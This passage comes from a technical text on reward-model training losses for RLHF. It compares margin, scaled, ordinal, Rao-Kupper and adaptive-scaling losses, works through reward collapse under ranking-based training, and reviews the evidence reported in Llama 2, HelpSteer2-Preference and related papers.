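Its slope is zero when 3σ(1 − d) = σ(1 + d). Substituting u = e^d gives u² − 2eu − 3 = 0, whose positive root is about 5.94. The best gap is therefore ln 5.94 ≈ 1.78, compared with 1.10 under the plain loss. Anyone who read 1.78 as log-odds would conclude that 86% of judges prefer A, when only 75% do.

The same margin adds 0.33 to the best gap at a 60% majority, 0.90 at 90% and 0.99 at 99%. This increases the gap by 81% at a 60% majority but by only 22% at 99%. Because the percentage increases differ, changing β cannot undo the effect.

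The scaled loss counts a vote with strength m as m votes. If m is the same for every vote, it multiplies the whole average loss and leaves the best gap at 1.10. The gap changes only if the average m differs between the votes for A and the votes for B. If three judges call A much better (m = 3) and the fourth calls B slightly better (m = 1), the weighted vote is 9 to 1 and the best gap is 2.20.

Most pairs have one label, and then what matters is the gradient weight. The table shows it for a pair with m = 3.

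| Current gap d | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

The scaled loss has three times the gradient of the plain loss at every gap, which matters most while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. The margin adds little to the gradient at that stage, but it continues to widen the gap long after the ranking is right. With the last section's simple penalty on gaps (λ = 0.01), the gap settles at 3.4 under the plain loss, 4.2 under the scaled loss and 5.8 under the margin loss.

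### Llama 2: a little accuracy and a different distribution

Meta proposed the margin form in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, compared responses from two versions of the language model and marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". They made about 1.4 million comparisons. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, and tried two margin schedules on the helpfulness model. The table gives the schedules and the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

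| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin, m | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large margin, m | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy, no margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Accuracy, small margin | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Accuracy, large margin | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margins helped most on pairs that annotators found easy to separate. The large margin did slightly worse than no margin on near-ties. The average gain was at most half a point, and the paper gives no error bars.

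The margin had a more striking effect on the rewards. Histograms of the test-set scores show that it pushed them towards the extremes, splitting them into a high group and a low group, and that the larger margin made the split more pronounced.

A rough calculation shows how uneven the stretching is. It uses the no-margin accuracies to estimate the share of judges who would pick the preferred response in each category. These estimates are probably too low, because the reward model makes its own mistakes. They would give the following best gaps.

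| Strength label | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1.33 | 2.08 | 4.03 |
| Better | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Slightly better | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The plain loss already gives stronger preferences larger reward gaps, because people disagree less about them. The large margin triples the largest gap and leaves the smallest unchanged. If β is 0.5 and both responses start out equally likely, the large margin raises the optimal policy's odds of producing the preferred response over the other from 14:1 to about 3,100:1 for a "significantly better" pair. The odds for a near-tie stay at 1.4:1.

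Llama 2 recommends further work on calibrating rewards, because reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution. But its ablation covers only reward models, so it doesn't show whether the split helped or harmed a policy. The paper also argues that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better chat model. That assumption is safer for rejection sampling, which trains the policy on best-of-n responses and so ignores the scale, than for PPO. The researchers used only rejection sampling in the early rounds. In later rounds they added PPO, and they rescaled the rewards before applying it, as a later section explains.

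Meta then dropped the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the improvements from the margin diminished as the data grew. One possible explanation is that a larger dataset contains more mixed verdicts on similar pairs, from which the plain loss can learn preference strength without a margin. Another is that annotators of the Llama 2 data chose "negligibly better / unsure" increasingly often as the models improved, and those pairs had no margin under either schedule. However, Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses for Llama 3, which makes the second explanation less convincing.

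### HelpSteer2-Preference: four ways to use the same answers

The scaled form comes from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), which compared it with the plain and margin forms and with regression reward models. A regression reward model learns to predict the rating that annotators gave a single response, here a helpfulness score from 0 to 4, by minimising the squared error. The squared loss in the last section applied instead to the gap between two responses. The rating scale fixes the reward scale. It also fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, since a 4 means "perfectly helpful" on every prompt.

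Earlier comparisons of regression with Bradley-Terry used different data for each. HelpSteer2-Preference had the same annotators first rate both responses to a prompt and then state a preference between them, from "slightly better" (m = 1) through "better" (2) to "much better" (3), with no option for a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs, and 6,766 pairs remained for training after filtering. The ratings and preferences cover prompts and responses from the same pool, but they don't match exactly because the filters applied only to the preferences.

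All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table gives their overall RewardBench accuracy, first for those trained directly from that language model and then for those trained further from the helpfulness regression model.

| Training | From the language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
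| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | |
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | |

The scaled loss did best of the three logistic losses in both columns, and came close to regression on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little as long as training uses preference strength. But the margin model also used preference strength, and when its training didn't start from the regression model, it did no better overall than the plain model, scoring 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 lower on reasoning.

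These differences are small. A score near 92 on RewardBench's 2,985 tasks has a standard error of about half a point. For each loss, HelpSteer2-Preference reports the checkpoint that scored highest on RewardBench. The ordering is plausible, but results from one dataset and one base model aren't enough to confirm it.

HelpSteer2-Preference illustrates the margin's weakness with an example. If annotators call A much better and the model gives A a lead of 1, the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.31 for the plain loss and 0.94 for the scaled loss. The paper argues that such a high loss on a correctly ranked pair could lead the model away from its correct prediction. However, training on that pair would push the model to increase A's lead. A better argument is that the margin shifts training effort from misranked pairs to pairs that are already ranked correctly.

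Regression and Bradley-Terry models also produce rewards on very different scales. A regression model's predictions typically stay between 0 and 4, while the best Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.65. A response that it scored at −15 was as likely to be preferred as rejected. That model combined the scaled loss with ExPO, a technique that moves the network's weights further in the direction training had already moved them. ExPO raised accuracy from 93.7 to 94.1 and may also have widened the range of scores, so the scaled loss may not be the only cause.

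#### Which policies the researchers trained

Of the three competing reward models, Wang and colleagues used only the best one, the scaled model with ExPO, for reinforcement learning. They trained policies on it with both PPO and REINFORCE (a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm). They also ran PPO with an older regression model, and that policy scored 49.3 on Arena Hard, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts, compared with 58.6 for the policy trained on the best model. But the older reward model had a different base model, different annotations and a RewardBench score of 88.8, so the gap between the policies can't be attributed to the loss.

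HelpSteer2-Preference used DPO to compare the plain, margin and scaled losses. They scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, with uncertainty of nearly three points either way. On AlpacaEval, which also uses a model as judge, they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. The paper presents the scaled loss as the best, but these differences are too small relative to the uncertainty to rank the three.

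The DPO runs were also a weak test of the margin. Of the two β values tried, tuning selected 0.001 for the margin version. Because DPO multiplies the change in the policy's log-odds by β, even a change of 100 produces a gap of only 0.1, far below a margin of 1, 2 or 3. The gradient weight therefore stays close to σ(m), which is 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95 for the three strengths. The margin gave stronger preferences more weight, as the scaled loss does, but with smaller differences between strengths.

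### Strength as a fraction of a vote

Margins raise the target for strong preferences. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, lower it for weak ones. They turn each label into a number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the share of people who would prefer the first response, and minimise

−z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log σ(−d),

where d is now the reward of the first response minus that of the second. The best gap for one such label is log(z/(1 − z)). A "slightly better" with z = 0.8 aims at 1.39, and a tie, with z = 0.5, aims at 0. A plain "better" still has z = 1 and no finite target. This resembles label smoothing, except that the annotator's answer determines the amount of smoothing for each pair.

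The method's one assumption, which Liu and colleagues call the wisdom of the crowd, is that the labels for any pair average out to the true share of people who prefer each option. If 80% of people prefer A and the labels are "better", "same" and "worse", the assumption holds if, for example, 60% of annotators answer "better" and 40% answer "same". The average loss is then the same as with two-way labels, so with unlimited data the best gap is still the log-odds. Unlike a margin, ordinal labels leave that target unchanged, and they reduce the noise around it. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels lower a standard bound on overfitting.

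They tested this with simulated annotators. A strong reward model supplied a preference probability for each pair in a public dataset, and they drew labels from those probabilities on scales with two, three or five levels. On RewardBench, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 76.7% with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. Training on the exact probabilities gave 81.9%. A 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Most of the gain came from adding a single middle option. The simulation satisfies the crowd assumption by construction, so these results don't show whether human annotators satisfy it.

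#### What ties do to the scale

Developers often discard tied pairs. Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench changed irregularly, by about two points at most, except when every pair was a tie. In that case, the model learned to give all responses the same reward.

The effect on scale was far larger. The researchers also measured each model's logistic loss against the simulated preference probabilities, which penalises reward gaps that are too wide. With no ties in the data, the 2-billion-parameter model had a loss of 6.48, although it ranked about 94% of held-out pairs from the same dataset correctly. A model that gave every response the same reward would have a loss of 0.69. Making a quarter of the pairs ties limited the scale, as mixed verdicts do in ordinary data, and brought the loss down to 0.60. It also raised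 accuracy by about one point.

The Rao-Kupper model of 1967 is an older way to handle ties, which extends Bradley-Terry with a parameter λ. The first response wins with probability σ(d − log λ), the second wins with probability σ(−d − log λ), and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The first expression is the margin form with m = log λ, so a loss with a constant margin is the part of the Rao-Kupper loss that covers wins. In the full model, tied pairs pull the reward gaps back towards zero. Training with the margin loss on decided pairs alone removes that pull but still pushes the gaps wider.

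Liu and colleagues reject the Rao-Kupper model for reward modelling because λ needs tuning, a five-level scale would need further parameters, and reward modelling does not require the probability of a tie. These are fair practical objections, but ordinal labels also require choosing numerical values, such as whether "slightly better" means 0.8 or 0.75.

### Margins without labels, and rewards with a ceiling

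Strength labels cost money, so some researchers compute the margin from the reward model itself. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) bases it on the model's confidence in each pair. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to role-play, where a chatbot imitates a fictional character. Its reward model can still generate text, and the margin is the log-probability the model assigns to the preferred reply minus the log-probability it assigns to the rejected one. When the rejected reply is more probable, the margin is negative and the required gap shrinks, which offers some protection against wrong labels.

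As printed, the formula sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in a reply, so a longer rejected reply increases the margin regardless of its quality. A rejected reply with 20 extra tokens at 1.5 nats each would add 30 to the margin, far more than any preference-strength label adds in Llama 2.

Agreement with human labels on whether a response stayed true to a character's background rose from 56.5% under the plain loss to 65.0% with the margin, and to 68.6% with an added term that preserved the model's ability to write. The baseline scored only 50.8% on characters absent from the training data, which is close to guessing. Fang and colleagues also trained policies on the reward models. On CharacterEval, a role-play benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter policy that started at 3.25 averaged 3.58 with the margin model and 3.26 with the plain one. The reward models only supplied preference pairs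 for DPO, so this result depends on how they ranked responses and not on the size of the gaps between their scores.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) bounds the scale instead. For each response, the reward model assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 9, and the reward is the probability-weighted average, so the gap between two rewards can't exceed 8. Training maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. That probability reaches 1 if the model puts all its probability on 5 for the preferred response and on 4 for the rejected one, so a clear preference doesn't require a large gap. During training, however, the gradients tend to push the two ratings towards opposite ends of the scale.

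An optional extra step uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to steer ratings into the top, middle or bottom third of the range. On role-play data, the plain logistic loss scored 63.5 overall, compared with 64.2 with a margin, 64.3 for the ordinal model and 65.4 for the ordinal model with quality labels. This score combines pairwise accuracy with tests of picking the best and worst responses. Without the labels, then, the ordinal model did about the same as a margin. With them, its ratings clustered at 7 to 9 for good responses and 1 to 3 for bad ones. Llama 2's margin produced a similar split, which Meta's researchers treated as a reason for caution. The ordinal model's range is fixed, so the split can't grow without limit, but a policy would still gain little reward for improving a good response to an excellent one.

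### Are strength labels too noisy to use?

Two people can agree that A is better and still disagree about whether it is "slightly" or "much" better. Agreement on the raw HelpSteer2 preferences was only 0.489 on weighted kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those lay more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Some of that rise is automatic, since removing disagreements improves agreement among the remaining judgements.

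The reward models provide better evidence. On the filtered data, the model trained with the scaled loss scored 93.7 on RewardBench, and the one trained with the plain loss scored 92.7. The scaled model's score fell to 92.7 when the researchers kept the pairs with widely spread judgements, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotator's judgement instead of the closest three. The noise therefore lowered the score by about as much as the strength labels had raised it, although the filters also removed doubt about which response was better. A developer with one annotator per pair can't filter in this way and may gain nothing from asking about strength.

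Labelling noise is uneven, which helps the scaled loss. Meta's annotators agreed more often on clearly different responses than on similar ones. Wang and colleagues expect most labelling errors among slight preferences, to which the scaled loss gives a third of the weight of strong ones. A margin reduces their weight much less. At a reward gap of zero, the gradient weight is 0.73 for m = 1 and 0.95 for m = 3. But the scaled loss also gives a strong preference recorded the wrong way round three times the weight of a slight one.

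The source of the labels also matters. For general data, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* used AI-generated quality labels with light manual correction. These labels raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on a test of verifiable correctness from 66.1 to 67.3 but lowered its RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. The paper suggests that label noise may have caused the drop. On the role-play data, which had careful manual labels, every measure improved.

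Adding annotators reduces random errors of this kind, but it doesn't resolve a difference in what the words mean. NVIDIA's guidelines reserve "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity or formatting, and allow "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't. Liu and colleagues would instead tell annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. If two answers differ only by a typing error, nearly everyone would prefer the clean one and call it slightly better. Matching the log-odds would then require a very large reward gap, while the strength label implies a small one, even though the annotators agree completely.

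## Reward collapse: when every prompt gets the same spread of rewards

Strength labels record how far apart two responses are, while a ranking records only their order, however many responses it covers. If a labeller ranks eight short stories, the best and the worst are seven places apart, and a reward model could learn to separate them by more than it separates neighbours. But two equally correct answers to a factual question can take neighbouring places, and so can a correct answer and a wrong one.

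Song, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, found that a reward model trained only on rankings gives very different prompts an identical distribution of rewards late in training, which they call reward collapse. For example, a collapsed model gives the same spread of rewards for a request for a short story about one's best friend and a question about the capital of New Zealand. The story request should produce a continuous range of rewards, because stories can be better or worse by degrees, while the factual question should produce only high and low ones.

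### One sum for every prompt

Suppose a labeller ranks n responses to a prompt, and let r₁ be the reward of the best response, r₂ that of the second best, and so on. Training maximises the sum of

U(rᵢ − rⱼ)

over all pairs in which response i ranks above response j. The function U, called the utility, rises with the gap. If U(z) = log σ(z), this is the logistic loss with its sign reversed. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in this way, on rankings of between four and nine responses per prompt.

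The prompt affects this sum only by determining which response has which rank. Once the rewards are in rank order, the sum is the same function of the n rewards for the story and for the capital city. When a network is flexible enough to maximise the sum for each prompt separately, which Song and colleagues call the interpolating regime, it therefore gives every prompt the same n rewards. It can still rank each prompt's responses correctly, because the prompt determines which response gets which reward.

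The theory has two main conditions. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, because without a limit the logistic version of the sum has no maximum and the gaps keep growing. The utility must also be strongly concave, meaning that its slope falls at least at some fixed rate as the gap widens, so widening a large gap adds less than widening a small one by the same amount. Under these conditions, exactly one set of rewards maximises the sum for each n. As n grows, these rewards approach the distribution that maximises the average of U(|X − X′|), where X and X′ are drawn from it independently. This expression does not involve the prompt, so the distribution is the same for every prompt.

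The argument also assumes that each prompt has one consistent ranking. If several people ranked the same responses and disagreed, some pairs would enter the sum in both directions, in proportions that differ between prompts, so the best reward gaps would differ too. Reward collapse is therefore a version of the single-label problem. One ranking of eight responses labels 28 pairs, but it labels each pair only once, so it can't show disagreement.

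### Four ranked responses

With four responses, we can work out the rewards by hand. The top reward is 1 and the bottom one is 0, since moving either inwards only narrows the gaps between rewards. We then have to place the middle two.

For U(z) = z, the sum of the six gaps simplifies to

3r₁ + r₂ − r₃ − 3r₄.

Raising r₂ widens its gaps to the two responses below and narrows only its gap to the one above, so the sum is largest when r₂ = 1. By the same reasoning r₃ = 0, and the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. (This utility is not strongly concave. With five responses the middle reward drops out of the sum and could take any value.)

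For U(z) = log z, two equal rewards would make the sum minus infinity, so all four must differ. Turning the scale upside down and reversing the ranking leaves the gaps unchanged, so the unique solution must be symmetric, with r₃ = 1 − r₂. The sum is then

2 log r₂ + 2 log(1 − r₂) + log(2r₂ − 1).

Setting its slope to zero gives 5r₂² − 5r₂ + 1 = 0, whose root above one half is 0.72. The four rewards are 1, 0.72, 0.28 and 0.

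These two solutions would suit different prompts. Rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 are sensible if two responses name Wellington as New Zealand's capital and two name Auckland. Rewards of 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 are much better for four stories of steadily declining quality. But whichever utility the developer picks, both prompts get the same set of rewards.

The effect on a policy could be large. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy under the log utility would produce the first Wellington answer about 16 times as often as the second, although both are correct and the labeller may have only slightly preferred the wording of one. Under the linear utility, it would produce the best and second-best stories equally often, and each about 22,000 times as often as the third. Changing β doesn't help, because both prompts share it.

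### Many responses

Song and colleagues derive the limiting distribution for several utilities. Many of these limits are Beta distributions, which are defined on the range from 0 to 1. When its two parameters are equal, a Beta distribution is symmetric, and lowering both puts more of the probability near 0 and 1. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution.

For U(z) = z^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, the limit is Beta((1 − γ)/2, (1 − γ)/2). As γ approaches 1, the utility becomes linear and the rewards split into two clusters, at 0 and 1. For U(z) = log z, the limit is Beta(½, ½). For U(z) = −z^(−γ), with γ above 0 and up to 1, it is Beta((1 + γ)/2, (1 + γ)/2), which is uniform at γ = 1. Lowering the exponent of z from near 1 to −1 therefore moves the rewards from two clusters to an even spread.

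The logistic utility behaves differently because its slope at a gap of zero is only ½. Giving responses the same reward therefore reduces the utility only slightly, and the limiting distribution has point masses at 0 and 1, so a fixed share of responses get exactly the bottom or the top reward. Solving the condition for the maximum numerically puts about 38% of the responses at each end, with the other 23% spread thinly between them.

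The table compares the cases. The middle rewards for four responses are calculated as above, and the last column gives the share of rewards within 0.1 of either end of the range when there are many responses.

| Utility U(z) | Four rewards | Limit for many responses | Near an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1, 1, 0, 0 | half at 0, half at 1 | 100% |
| √z | 1, 0.82, 0.18, 0 | Beta(¼, ¼) | 62% |
| log z | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | Beta(½, ½) | 41% |
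| −1/z | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | uniform | 20% |
| log σ(z) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | point masses at 0 and 1, the rest between | 81% |

The logistic row depends on the range allowed for the rewards. If the range is 0 to 10 instead, the same loss gives almost evenly spaced rewards of 10, 6.7, 3.3 and 0. For the powers and the logarithm, a wider range stretches the solution without changing its shape. A developer who caps the rewards when using the logistic loss is therefore also choosing, probably unintentionally, whether the reward model treats prompts as factual or open-ended.

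### A utility for each kind of prompt

Because a single utility function U gives every prompt the same spread of rewards, Song and colleagues propose prompt-aware training, which chooses U according to how open-ended the prompt is. For a question with a definite answer, it uses a nearly linear U, which pushes rewards to the two ends of the range. For a creative request, it uses one such as −1/z, which spreads them out. The rest of the training stays the same, and the rankings need no extra labels.

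This works by adding a judgement about the prompt that the rankings don't contain. The spread still depends on the utility and not on the quality of the particular responses, which is a weakness that doesn't show up in the two example prompts. The symmetry in the four-response calculation holds for every strongly concave utility and every number of responses, so the top half of the rewards always mirrors the bottom half. Suppose that only one of four responses names Wellington. No utility in the scheme can produce the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The linear utility still gives 1, 1, 0, 0, so one wrong answer earns the same reward as the right one. The log utility gives the right answer the highest reward, but it gives the best wrong answer 0.72 and the worst 0.

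Strength labels like those in HelpSteer2-Preference can represent that case, since an annotator could mark the Wellington answer as much better than each of the others, and the others as nearly equal to one another. A prompt-aware utility requires only one decision per prompt, but it is cruder.

### The experiment

Public preference datasets mostly have two responses per prompt and noisy labels, so Song and colleagues built their own dataset, in which they defined the true quality of a response as its length in words. They took questions from LongForm, a collection of questions with long answers, and made eight responses to each question by cutting its answer at different points.

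Each question was randomly assigned to one of two types. For "open-ended" questions, the lengths of the eight responses were spread almost evenly between 10 and 80 words. For "concrete" questions, they clustered around 30 and 60 words. The reward model could identify the type from a sentence added to the prompt. The model was DeBERTa V3, which is far smaller than the language models behind current chatbots. It was trained on 8,192 questions and tested on 16.

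The researchers trained it with several fixed utilities, including z, log z, −1/z and the logistic utility, adjusting some so they stayed defined when the model ranked a pair wrongly. They also trained it with a prompt-aware utility that used z for concrete questions and −1/z for open-ended ones. They checked for collapse by plotting the rewards of the eight responses and comparing the curves for the two question types as training went on.

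With every fixed utility, the curves for the two types converged until they were nearly the same. As the theory predicts, the linear utility left the rewards polarised on both types, −1/z left them evenly spread on both, and the logistic utility clustered them at the two ends. This happened on the test questions as well as the training ones. With the prompt-aware utility, the curves stayed apart, polarised for concrete questions and more even for open-ended ones.

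The result for fixed utilities is good evidence that the mechanism occurs in a trained network, not only in an idealised one that sets every reward freely. The collapse on test questions is the strongest part of this evidence, because the model had never seen their rankings. The result is weaker evidence about how often collapse happens in practice, because length is an easy feature to learn, every ranking was free of error, and each prompt stated its own type.

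The remedy's success is less informative, because the researchers assigned each question its type and gave each type the utility whose solution matches its response lengths. Responses to concrete questions fell into two clusters, and the linear utility produces two clusters of rewards whatever the data look like. A harder test would use concrete questions with, say, one long response and seven short ones, which the symmetric solution would fit poorly.

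### How much of this applies to ordinary reward models

Rewards collapse late in training. Earlier, the network has learned broad features but not every ranking, and the rewards still reflect real differences between responses. In the length experiment, a partly trained model probably gives responses of 59 and 61 words about the same score, because they look alike. Only further training on the ranking separates their scores. Stopping early therefore avoids the collapse, and many developers already train reward models for just one pass over the data to prevent overfitting. Underfitting preserves the differences between prompts and also keeps logistic rewards finite.

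Developers still have to decide when to stop training, and pairwise accuracy is a poor guide because it may keep improving while the spreads of rewards for different kinds of prompt converge. To catch the problem, they would have to compare those spreads during training, as Song and colleagues did.

Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 also differs from common practice. The usual linear output layer, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, doesn't restrict the score to that range, and Lambert presents the Bradley-Terry model with unbounded scores. The theorems about limiting distributions don't cover unbounded scores.

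The cause remains even without the limit. If training could adjust each response's reward independently, starting from zero, the sum would push the four rewards of every prompt along the same path. At any moment all prompts would have the same spread, and that spread would keep growing. In a real network the gaps grow unevenly, so the spreads would differ between prompts, but for reasons that have little to do with how open-ended the prompts are.

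The number of responses matters more. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as using pairs. With two responses and rewards between 0 and 1, the best rewards are 1 and 0 under any increasing utility. With three, they are 1, ½ and 0 under any strongly concave one. The choice among such utilities affects the rewards only when there are at least four responses, so the remedy has no effect on ordinary pairs. For pairs, the underlying complaint reduces to the single-label problem.

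Prompt-aware training also requires classifying the prompts, and many real prompts are hard to classify. Whether a summary is factually accurate is close to a yes-or-no question, but its readability is a matter of degree. Code passes or fails its tests, but two working programs can differ a great deal in clarity. A language model could sort prompts with little compute, and the parameter γ allows for intermediate cases. However, any sorting mistake would affect the rewards directly, because the chosen utility determines their spread. The next section describes work that avoids classification by learning a separate scale for each pair.

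Song and colleagues did not train a policy on their reward models, so it remains unknown whether reward collapse harms policies in practice or whether the prompt-aware utility helps. No later work appears to have repeated the experiment with human rankings or a larger reward model.

### Related failures, and other uses of the name

Later papers describe a different way for a reward model to lose information about the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) is about reward gaps that depend too much on the responses and too little on the prompt. A model with such gaps can rank its training pairs correctly and then fail when the same responses appear under another prompt, even one from the training data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *DARM* (2026), trace a similar failure to the data. In some examples the quality of a response hardly depends on the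 context, and training on them makes the reward model more likely to ignore the context in other examples.

These models get rankings wrong, but a collapsed model can still rank responses correctly. If the question changes from New Zealand's capital to its largest city, a collapsed model can still move Auckland above Wellington. Its only failure is that it gives the responses to the new question the same set of rewards as the responses to a request for a story. Measuring accuracy on swapped prompts would therefore detect the failures in these two papers but not reward collapse, so neither paper confirms the findings of Song and colleagues.

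Some research uses the term "reward collapse" for unrelated problems in how a policy behaves as it trains, which don't involve a reward model fitted to rankings. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), it means that a reasoning model trained to be brief starts to write very short solutions and loses accuracy. A run counts as collapsed if the solutions fall below a set length, such as 500 tokens on a mathematics benchmark, and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 training steps. A tiny length penalty on wrong answers was enough to cause this by step 800, and removing the penalty prevented it. In *RAGEN-2* (2026), the term means that a policy's attempts at the same task come to earn nearly equal rewards late in training, which leaves little to learn from.

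## Adaptive preference scaling: a separate scale for each pair

*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives every pair its own scale, τ. Unlike prompt-aware training, the method doesn't require classifying prompts, because training sets τ from the ordinary labels. Under the logistic loss, the reward gap grows with the log-odds at the same rate for every pair. Hong and colleagues want it to grow more slowly for pairs on which people are divided and faster for clear pairs, because they expect the resulting rewards to suit policy training better. The gaps then no longer equal the log-odds, but the researchers aren't trying to calibrate them.

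### From a worst case to a loss

The loss comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model against the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. Here the worst case is computed separately for each pair. Suppose A is labelled as better than B, and let d be A's reward minus B's. The worst case puts weight q on a loss of −d and weight 1 − q on a loss of 0, with q chosen to make the average loss as high as possible. This lowers q if the rewards are in the right order and raises it if they are in the wrong order.

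Two things keep the opponent close to an even split. Write K(q) for the KL divergence of the weights from ½ and ½, which is log 2 + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q). The opponent pays a penalty of τ₀ · K(q), and K(q) may not exceed a limit ρ₀. The loss for the pair is the largest value of

−qd − τ₀ · K(q), subject to K(q) ≤ ρ₀.

A Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price for exceeding the limit, turns the hard limit into a second penalty. Let τ = τ₀ + λ. Apart from a constant, the problem is then to find

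the minimum over τ ≥ τ₀ of the maximum over q of −qd − τ · K(q) + ρ₀τ.

For a fixed τ, the slope in q is −d − τ log(q/(1 − q)). This is zero at q = σ(−d/τ), and substituting that value gives the adaptive loss:

−τ log σ(d/τ) + ρτ, where ρ = ρ₀ − log 2.

With τ₀ = 1 and no limit on K(q), this is the logistic loss minus a constant. The limit allows τ to differ between pairs. Hong and colleagues also give τ an upper bound, because the best τ for a clear pair would otherwise be infinite.

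### Finding τ

For each training pair, the algorithm holds the two rewards fixed and searches for the τ that minimises the loss. The loss is convex in τ, so Newton's method works well. The search starts from τ = 1. Each step divides the slope by the curvature to estimate the distance to the minimum, moves τ by that amount and clips the result to the allowed range. With a gap of 2 and ρ₀ = 0.2, the first three steps give 1.30, 1.40 and 1.41, the last of which matches the exact answer to two decimal places. Hong and colleagues used three steps for robots and five for language models, and these steps add little computation to training. The reward model then takes a gradient step with τ fixed at the value found. Once the reward model is trained, the algorithm discards every τ, so the policy trains on the rewards alone.

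The slope of the loss in τ is ρ₀ − K(σ(d/τ)), which is zero when the size of the gap divided by τ equals a constant that depends only on ρ₀ (about 1.42 for ρ₀ = 0.2). Within its bounds, the best τ is therefore the size of the current gap divided by this constant, and nothing else about the pair affects it. The adaptive loss is thus a fixed function of the gap, like the hinge or squared loss. It gets no more information about preference strength than the logistic loss does, and still depends on mixed verdicts over similar pairs.

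The table gives the gradient weight for ρ₀ = 0.2 and τ between 0.1 and 5.

| Current gap d | Best τ | Adaptive | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.41 | 0.805 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.195 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.195 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 3.52 | 0.195 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.119 | 0.00005 |

The weight stays at 0.195 for gaps between 0.14 and 7.1, so the loss falls in a straight line over that range. It pushes small correct gaps less than the logistic loss does and large ones much more. For a pair with one label, a large gap therefore grows faster than under the logistic loss, which slows that growth. In the earlier rough model, where a gap grows at a rate equal to its weight, the gap reaches 10 after about 55 units of time, compared with about 22,000 under the logistic loss.

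### The best gap, and the jump near 80%

Proposition 3.1 in the paper gives the best gap when a share p of judges prefers A:

d = τ · log(p/(1 − p)).

This is τ times the gap under the logistic loss. Substituting it back leaves (H(p) + ρ) · τ, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the vote, a measure of how divided the judges are. This expression is linear in τ, so its minimum lies at one of the two bounds. τ goes to the lower bound if the judges are divided enough for H(p) + ρ to be positive, and to the upper bound if H(p) + ρ is negative.

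With scale bounds of 0.1 and 5 and ρ₀ = 0.2, the scale switches from the lower bound to the upper at p = 0.805. A pair with a 75% majority has a reward gap of 0.11, a tenth of the logistic gap, while a pair with a 90% majority has a gap of 10.99, five times the logistic gap.

| Preference probability p | Logistic | Adaptive | Adaptive, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
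| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 0.81 | 1.45 | 7.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 10.99 | 2.02 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 22.98 | 7.32 |

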